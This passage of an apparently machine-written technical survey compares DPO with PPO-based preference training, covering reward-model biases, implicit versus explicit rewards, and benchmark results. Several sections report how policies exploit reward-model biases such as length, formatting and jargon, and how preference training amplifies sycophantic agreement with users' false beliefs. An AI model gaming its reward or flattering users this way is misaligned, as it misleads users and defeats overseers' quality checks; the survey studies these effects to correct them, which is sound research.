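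Length accounts for only part of the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length correction to DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. DPO's loss and its accuracy at ranking pairs did not track the win rate, so developers need to test the model's answers directly to know when to stop training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of data. In their model, the best possible gain in quality grows roughly as

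√( min(K, log M) )

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference model brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Data runs out of force quickly by this rule. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which allows a gain only 12 percent larger.

The upper limit applies however the policy uses the comparisons, so it covers DPO in principle. But the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, while a real model can learn from one answer about similar ones. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula only with separate reward models, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

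### Flattery, formatting and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured reward models' preference for five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared people's choices between the versions with those of four reward models. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases on average across the five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

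Some of this seems to start as a small imbalance in the data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly than people in the test did. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other had none, but the reward models favored lists about as much as people in the test did. A developer may still want fewer lists, but the reward models' preference for them is consistent with the annotators' choices.

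A few hundred pairs can be enough to make a reward model favor lists or bold text. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer with bold text or lists from a dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added some pairs in which the formatted answer won. They tested the resulting reward models on pairs that differed only in formatting. Adding pairs that favored lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent. Adding the same share of pairs that favored bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent.

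They then used these reward models to rank new answers from Llama 3 8B, and trained that model with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. It used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs. Zhang and colleagues also ran online DPO and PPO, and conclude that methods which keep generating and scoring new answers exploit such biases especially easily, because adding formatting is easier than improving content. These experiments are the closest thing to a controlled comparison for formatting, but the bias reached DPO through a reward model's rankings, so they do not show what DPO would learn from the original biased pairs.

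Whether an answer is flattering depends on the user as well as on the text. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and prove that preference training increases it exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(r/β) under the reference model than correcting answers do. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. The best policy then agrees 41 percent of the time when β is 1, and 98 percent when β is 0.1.

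The increase in agreement is smaller if the reference model already puts high probability on the correct answer. If it agrees only 1 percent of the time, the best policy agrees 1.6 percent of the time with beta at 1, but 60 percent of the time with beta at 0.1. The exponential also gives extra weight to unusually high rewards, so if beta is low enough, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards could make agreement more common even if corrections have the higher average reward.

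Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards often favored agreement and that the policy's behavior shifted in every configuration they tried. Their theorem also applies to a DPO policy if its implicit reward replaces the reward model's score, because every DPO policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward.

### Where developers can correct a bias

Both methods learn from the pairs, so correcting the pairs could help either one. Singhal and colleagues tried two such corrections with PPO, as well as changes to the reward and the KL penalty. Each table cell gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash means they report no result for that policy.

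| Change | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balance the pairs by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Add pairs with an answer to the wrong prompt | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Subtract a length penalty from the reward | – | – | 72, 44% |

Balancing means discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each difference in length. It worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the answers became shorter than the starting model's and the win rate rose. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data ranked only 52.6 percent of held-out pairs correctly, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward still depended strongly on length after balancing. The mismatched pairs trained the reward model to score even a rejected answer to the question asked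 above a good answer to a different question. This reduced the effect of length on the reward without lowering accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten the policy's answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also add training pairs, in which the original chosen answer is preferred to a rejected answer rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points over vagueness and 17.1 over jargon, but only 3.4 over length. It rose by about 4 points each for lists and flattery, because the reward models had favored these no more than people did and the new pairs made the models penalize them too much. The study did not train policies, so it is unknown whether the gains survive reinforcement learning or carry over to DPO.

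Developers can test a separate reward model for bias before they use it to train the policy. They can score pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting, correct the model, and test it again. With DPO, they can see the bias only in the trained policy, and they have to train that policy again to correct it. DPO's length correction is still simple to apply, and it aims at the same solution as subtracting a length penalty from the reward in reinforcement learning. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, reinforcement learning with such a penalty often failed to train.

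Such penalties need a feature that a program can measure, such as the number of tokens, which is easy to count. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than under the reference model. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of each agreeing answer would keep the rate at 30 percent. To apply this penalty, developers need a reliable way to recognize agreement, including when a user's question only implies a false belief.

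## Ranking new responses: implicit reward against explicit reward model

A model can easily learn a preference for long answers from the data, but it has more difficulty learning the preference that annotators meant to express. That intended preference is useful only if the model can apply it to responses that nobody has compared. Experimenters can test whether it can under both methods, because DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model can each score any response.

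Experimenters train a DPO model and an explicit reward model from the same language model on the same preference pairs. They then count how often the DPO model's implicit reward and the explicit reward model each give the chosen response in a new pair the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The test uses only stored responses and involves no reinforcement learning, so neither on-policy training nor PPO can influence the result.

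The new pairs can come from the same source as the training pairs or be out-of-distribution, with different kinds of prompts or responses. Out-of-distribution accuracy matters for reinforcement learning because the policy's responses change during training and the reward model has to score them.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports an early comparison of DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. Both models were trained on the preference pairs in the same order. The implicit reward ranked fewer validation pairs correctly than the explicit reward model across three model sizes and four random seeds. However, both models used the reward model's training settings, which may not have suited DPO.

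### Accuracy on five unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the settings for each scorer separately. They used six preference datasets. People labelled four of them, the conversation datasets Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, WebGPT, and a summarization dataset. GPT-4 labelled the other two, UltraFeedback and Nectar. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all six, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The table averages the results over the three models.

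| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Five others, implicit | Five others, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52 percent of the comparisons. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 percent. Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy gap of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7, but no gap in their detailed results exceeds 5.

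There were exceptions with Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena. The implicit reward did about 1 point better than the explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and Nectar, and it averaged 60.1 percent against 56.3 on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. After training on either of the other datasets, the explicit reward model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

The six datasets differ in their prompts, responses and judges, so a low score might just mean that the new judges had different preferences. Lin and colleagues therefore used Gemma 2B to test one change at a time. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same annotators. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate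 in both tests.

### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

The two scorers can share nearly all of their network and use the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference in accuracy to how each one computes its score. The explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding at the end of the response, h(x, y), and multiplies it by a learned vector u:

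explicit score = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward instead adds up the log ratios of the response's individual tokens.

To see what this changes, follow one training step on one preference pair. Suppose for simplicity that the hidden embeddings stay fixed, so the explicit reward model can change only u, and the policy can change only its token vectors. The step adds a multiple of h(chosen) − h(rejected) to u. The score of any other response then changes in proportion to

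h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

The tokens of the new response affect this expression only through its hidden embedding. Suppose the prompt asks whether a statement is true, the chosen response is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". Suppose also that their hidden embeddings are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). If the network places "Certainly" at (0.9, 0.4) and "Nope" at (−0.9, 0.4), and neither word was in the reward model's training data, the step still raises the score of "Certainly" by 1.8 units and lowers that of "Nope" by the same amount.

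DPO's step moves the token vector of "Yes" towards the hidden embedding of the prompt and the token vector of "No" away from it. The vectors of "Certainly" and "Nope" stay where they are. Their probabilities change only because all the probabilities must add up to 1:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Certainly | 0.20 | 0.16 |
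| Nope | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Razin and colleagues prove that all one-token responses absent from the training data keep equal implicit rewards however long training lasts, provided that the hidden embeddings are fixed and both the implicit and explicit rewards can fit the training pairs. For example, "Certainly" and "Nope" both lose a fifth of their probability, so their implicit rewards are equal. Ranking such responses by implicit reward is therefore no better than guessing. The explicit reward model can rank them correctly, but only if the original network already places responses with similar meanings close together.

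With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guess. Each token in a training response affects each token in a new response. The effect is proportional to the similarity of the hidden embeddings just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s

Here m is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The new token's probability at the training token's position is p, and the training token's probability at the new token's position is q. The last term, s, measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap. It is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability at one position times its probability at the other.

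Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "yes", 0.3 to "certainly" and 0.1 to "no" at both positions, so s is 0.46. Training on a chosen "yes" gives another "yes" a coefficient of 0.26, "certainly" −0.44 and "no" −0.24. The coefficient is more negative for the synonym than for the opposite because the model already assigned the synonym a higher probability.

The rejected response has similar effects with the sign reversed. In the one-token example, the combined effects on the two unseen words are equal. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different text, so the combined effects may not be equal. A response that means the same as the chosen one can then end up with the lower score. The derivation adapts one from the study of likelihood displacement, which Razin also led.

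### Rewording, translation and change of subject

Real training also changes the hidden embeddings, so Razin and colleagues let every weight change in their experiments. Their first prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both learned to rank these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. Razin and colleagues then reworded the responses, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Across four small language models, the explicit reward models still made no mistakes, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time.

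An accuracy of 2 percent is far below chance, so the implicit reward must have learned something that led it to rank the new wordings backwards. The word "My" may be responsible. Half of the original rejected responses began with "My" and none of the chosen ones did, so DPO would have made that opening less likely. But both of the reworded responses that agree begin with "My". This explanation fits the theory, but it also suggests that the result depends heavily on the few phrases in the test. The experiment shows that the implicit reward can fail completely after rewording, but doesn't measure how often it does.

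The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both scorers on 2,000 pairs of general chat responses from UltraFeedback and, in separate runs, on 1,000 pairs of solutions to math problems from RewardMATH. They had GPT-4.1 reword the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap as possible and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

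| Test pairs | Chat training, implicit | Chat training, explicit | Maths training, implicit | Maths training, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 57.9 | 68.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6 | 64.5 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardBench, maths | 73.7 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 98.8 |
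| RewardBench, code | 83.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 60.4 |

After chat training, the explicit reward model did better on every version of UltraFeedback. But rewording barely widened its lead, which was 10.6 points on the original responses and 10.8 on the reworded ones. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already resemble the training responses in meaning but differ in wording, so the original test is partly a test of rewording. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not explain why the lead shrank to 3 points in French and 5 in Spanish, where nearly every token is different.

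The maths runs support Razin and colleagues' account more strongly. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward both ranked 97 percent of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's maths problems, the explicit reward model scored 99 percent, while the implicit reward fell almost to chance. They count the switch between datasets as a change of wording because the subject is the same, although two maths datasets could differ in other ways too.

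When the test subject differed from the training subject, the implicit reward often did better. It led on code by 8 points after chat training and by 14 after maths training. It also led by 22 points on RewardBench's maths problems after chat training, but the two scorers tied on RewardMATH. After maths training, neither scorer reached 50 percent on any version of the chat data, so the small differences there mean little. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implicit reward's advantage on code to future work. An explicit reward model is therefore not necessarily the better choice for scoring a subject missing from the training pairs.

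The small training sets may have enlarged some of the gaps. With around 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, Lin and colleagues found an average gap of less than 2 points on new pairs from that dataset, compared with more than 10 here. The two studies also used different models and numbers of training passes, so the amount of data is only one possible explanation.

Razin and colleagues ruled out several other causes. The pattern held when they varied the learning rate and beta. It also held when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when the explicit reward model averaged the hidden embeddings of the whole response instead of using only the last one.

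They also tested a scorer that shows the language model a response, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. After chat training, this scorer ranked 71.4 percent of the original UltraFeedback pairs correctly and 66.7 percent of the reworded ones, much closer to the explicit reward model than to the implicit reward. Because this score is also a token probability, the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens rather than from token probabilities in general.

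### Is the implicit reward worse because writing is harder than judging?

Another possible explanation is that DPO trains one model both to rank answers and to write them, since raising an answer's implicit reward also makes the policy more likely to write it. Recognizing a correct answer is often easier than writing one, so the implicit reward might rank badly because the policy has trouble learning to write correct answers.

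Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers accurately by implicit reward even if it rarely generates correct ones. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1. If the reference model gave correct answers a total probability of one in a trillion, the new policy would produce one about once in 45 million attempts.

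They confirmed this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained both scorers from Pythia 1B, a small open model, on 1,000 networks of ten points each. In each pair, the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected one was not. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of the pairs correctly, and the explicit reward model ranked 98.0 percent correctly. The DPO policy produced no valid routes when given one attempt at each of the 1,200 networks.

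The difficulty of writing good answers therefore does not by itself explain poor ranking. It could still explain why a DPO policy writes worse answers than one trained by reinforcement learning, as Swamy and colleagues argue. Razin and colleagues leave that possibility open.

### A benchmark of finished models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether scorers adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four, for instance by mentioning a workshop for teenagers. Each prompt has two paraphrases.

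| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO, implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B, implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

A scorer that ignored the prompt and always put the four responses in the same order would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly and choose the best response a quarter of the time. The two DPO models did only slightly better. Length may be part of the reason, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and the responses range from terse to verbose. But RM-Mistral-7B, which has an explicit reward, did no better than a scorer that ignored the prompt.

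Zhou and Li conclude from the two Tulu models that explicit reward models are better at judging responses than DPO policies. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. The models in the benchmark come from several developers who used different training data. Zhou and Li report that the two Tulu models were built on the same base model, but not whether they were trained on the same preference comparisons.

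### Ranking accuracy and the policy's own writing

None of these accuracies measures the quality of the responses a policy generates. A DPO policy generates a response token by token from its probabilities, without comparing finished responses by their implicit rewards. In the Hamiltonian experiment, the policy could not generate a single correct route, even though its implicit reward ranked almost every pair correctly.

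Razin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward model gives different responses similar scores, even if it ranks them correctly. On new chat pairs, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.01 standard deviations for the explicit reward model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. The larger gap would favor the explicit reward model as a training signal, but Razin and colleagues did not train a policy on either score in their experiments.

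Lin and colleagues used both scorers to train policies, starting with a Gemma 2B policy trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, one of the scorers picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on these new pairs. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model and to 11.1 percent with the implicit reward. The more accurate scorer led to better responses, but the experiment used only one small model. Both runs also used DPO for the updates, so the experiment does not show how either policy would compare with one trained by PPO.

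## Trained models compared on the same preference data

Experimenters train a model with each method and compare the quality of the models' new responses. The responses may be rated by a person, another language model, or a reward model not used in training, or they may be checked against known answers. Much of the evidence still comes from three 2024 studies that compared direct methods with reinforcement learning in this way.

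### A large gap in safety training

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, first prove that any policy that maximizes the reinforcement learning objective for a fitted reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss don't maximize that objective. Their example resembles the earlier one with responses A, B and C, except that the reference model never produces C. The DPO loss still allows a policy that usually answers C, but PPO could not learn that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. With real language models the penalty would be finite, because they give every response some probability.

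One experiment used small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some unseen responses too high a reward, but PPO still learned the best policy. PPO samples such responses during training, so the KL penalty applies to them, while DPO's loss never includes them.

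Xu and colleagues ran the main safety experiment with Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models scored the results, measuring helpfulness relative to a published model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
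| General fine-tuning only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The extra fine-tuning used safe responses from the preference data, which brought the starting model closer to the text in the pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between model and data hurts DPO more than PPO. The extra fine-tuning did improve safety more for DPO, but PPO had almost no room to improve there, and helpfulness rose about equally with both methods.

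Iterative DPO, with a reward model labelling new responses before each round, matched PPO on safety but left the model much less helpful.

The composition of the data also affected both methods. When Xu and colleagues removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, DPO reached 95.8 percent safe responses with a helpfulness of −2.86, while PPO reached 94.9 percent with a helpfulness of −8.04. PPO's reward model had learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe. DPO had the better-matched starting model, but the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that PPO can surpass other methods in all cases.

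On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, an outside reward model scored the fine-tuned model at 0.53, DPO at 0.61, iterative DPO at 0.68 and PPO at 0.72. Iterative DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains on new responses labelled by a reward model, which closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won on 42 of 100 prompts, DPO won on 30, and 28 were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human judges favored PPO by 45 to 29, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60 percent of the time.

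### A small gap across broader tests

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on each of five datasets. For each dataset, DPO and the reward model used the same pairs, at most 60,908. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, which cover factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

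| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogue comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Models trained with PPO outscored those trained with DPO on all five preference datasets, by 0.7 points on average. They did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The safety advantage comes almost entirely from the models trained on Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. With the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. PPO's models were far more likely to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

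The choice of data made a much larger difference. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Dataset size does not explain this range, since 9,270 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset did about as well as 158,530 of Anthropic's. How ratings were turned into labels mattered as much as the choice between DPO and PPO. UltraFeedback gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, also a difference of 0.7 points.

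Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve PPO with better reward models, but a reward model's ranking accuracy poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed. The first reward model had 13 billion parameters and was trained only on UltraFeedback. The researchers tested each reward model by using it to choose the best of 16 answers from the starting model. With a 70-billion-parameter version, this selection improved scores by 10.3 points instead of 5.8, but the PPO policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that increase came from grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. Training the smaller reward model on six datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

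The larger reward model did allow PPO to use prompts that nobody had labelled. Running PPO on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, raised accuracy on its test set from the starting model's 46 percent to 62 percent. DPO would have needed preference pairs for those prompts. PPO's results depend on the reward model, however, and with the smaller one trained on UltraFeedback, PPO did worse when it used maths prompts than when it used UltraFeedback's own. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general mixture did not raise the overall average.

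### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

Neither study separates the effects of the reward model, the fresh responses and the optimizer. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the optimizer the same by using IPO's loss for both offline and online training. Offline training applied the loss to stored pairs. In online training, the policy generated two new responses at each step, and a preference model trained on the stored pairs chose the better one.

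An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human annotators, labelled the stored pairs and later judged the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave higher win rates on all four datasets, even though the experimenters tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

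Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. Training on them in the original order would have reproduced the online run. In random order, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. The online and shuffled runs used the same responses and labels, so neither coverage nor the preference model can explain the difference between them. The runs differed in whether the policy trained on each response at about the time it would have written it. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

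Other explanations also failed:

- **Better responses:** Offline training on pairs written by the finished online policy improved the starting model only slightly.
- **Better ranking:** Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of stored pairs correctly and online policies less than half, but the online policies wrote better responses.
- **Larger policies:** The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

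The coverage result depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, online training still beat training on the original pairs on most datasets, but training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. Under IPO, shuffled pairs also came closer to online training on two of three datasets when the policies were larger.

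Developers can apply part of this finding without online training. Offline results improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. The first updates then act on text the model itself produces.

### Keeping the reward model fixed

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline, semi-online and online DPO on a more recent model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each, one copy of the model writes responses while another trains. In offline DPO, the writing copy never changes. In semi-online DPO, it receives the trained weights after a set number of steps, and in online DPO, after every step. The study also included GRPO, a relative of PPO.

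For open-ended chat, every method used prompts from real conversations and the same existing reward model. Even offline DPO used the reward model, to pick the starting model's best and worst responses as training data. The table gives results on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 |
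| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses made a large difference, even when the reward model and DPO's loss stayed the same. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less, and each did better on one of the two benchmarks. *DDO-RM* (2026) argues that a fair comparison with PPO needs the same reward model, the same prompts and the same number of generated responses. The comparison between online DPO and GRPO meets at least the first two conditions.

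Offline DPO also used a separate reward model, so the experiment did not test whether having one helps when all the responses are stored. It also used only one starting model. Online DPO on these prompts improved chat performance but lowered accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 47.4 to 35.0 percent.

The choice of reinforcement learning optimizer can still affect the results. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with a new method, DPPO, using the same reward model for both. DPPO reached higher rewards with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policies were trained to increase those same rewards, so the rewards may overstate how much the answers improved.

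### When a model's own responses are worse training data

Fresh responses can be a disadvantage if the model writes poorly. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's stored responses or the model's own responses. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

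| Starting model | Before | Stored responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively, learned more from its own responses. Zephyr learned more from the stored responses, which came from many models, including GPT-4. But after a first round on stored responses, when Zephyr scored 20.8, it gained more from its own. A second round on its own responses raised its score to 33.3, while a second round on stored responses raised it to 23.8. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality responses close to its own.

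This need not conflict with the results from Tang's team, whose starting models had been fine-tuned on the stored responses. Those models could already write similar text, while Zephyr's own responses were probably much worse than UltraFeedback's. These results don't support a general rule, because training Phi-2 on its own responses made it worse even after a round of training on stored ones.

### Code and maths with checkable answers

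Comparisons on coding and maths tasks with automatic checks show how well each method uses a reliable reward, but not what it learns from human preferences.

Xu and colleagues found the largest differences between DPO and PPO on programming problems. They trained Code Llama 34B, using test cases in place of a reward model. On the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6 percent within five attempts. Iterative DPO lowered this to 34.2 percent, and PPO raised it to 44.4 percent. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2 percent of the problems, PPO 22.4 percent, iterative DPO 3.2 percent and ordinary DPO none.

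A score of zero suggests that DPO training had collapsed, and Xu and colleagues report that the model wrote many meaningless snippets. The starting model also matters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24 percent of APPS problems when training started from the pretrained version and 12.8 percent when it started from a version fine-tuned for the task. With PPO, the model solved 13.8 and 15.1 percent, respectively.

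Online DPO removes most of offline DPO's disadvantage in maths. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, where a program checked each answer, offline DPO raised accuracy on competition problems from 47.4 to 53.7 percent. Online DPO reached 58.7 percent and GRPO 58.1 percent. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9 percent, even though the copy of the model that generated the answers received new weights only every 100 steps.

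*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on grade-school maths using Qwen 2.5 models. With 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO solved 58.0 percent of the problems, ordinary fine-tuning 54.4 and DPO 49.1. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of the GRPO variant. With 7 billion, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8 to 83.9 percent, but Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size. None of the DPO variants tested, including IPO, was significantly better than the original.

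These scores partly measure whether a model writes its answer in the expected format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7 percent under strict marking and 62.9 percent when the marking program accepted other formats. On harder maths problems, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored within about half a point of each other.

DPO has also matched or outperformed GRPO on some specialized tasks with automatic scores. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a planner trained with DPO led to success on 21 percent of instructions, compared with 18 percent for one trained with GRPO. The paper suggests that DPO suits the task because scores vary widely in size between instructions, and the planner only has to rank plans for the same instruction. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for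 Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) found that GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several scores, while an offline variant of DPO improved the search results. The offline method had no advantage when there was only a single reward.

### Cost, settings and judges

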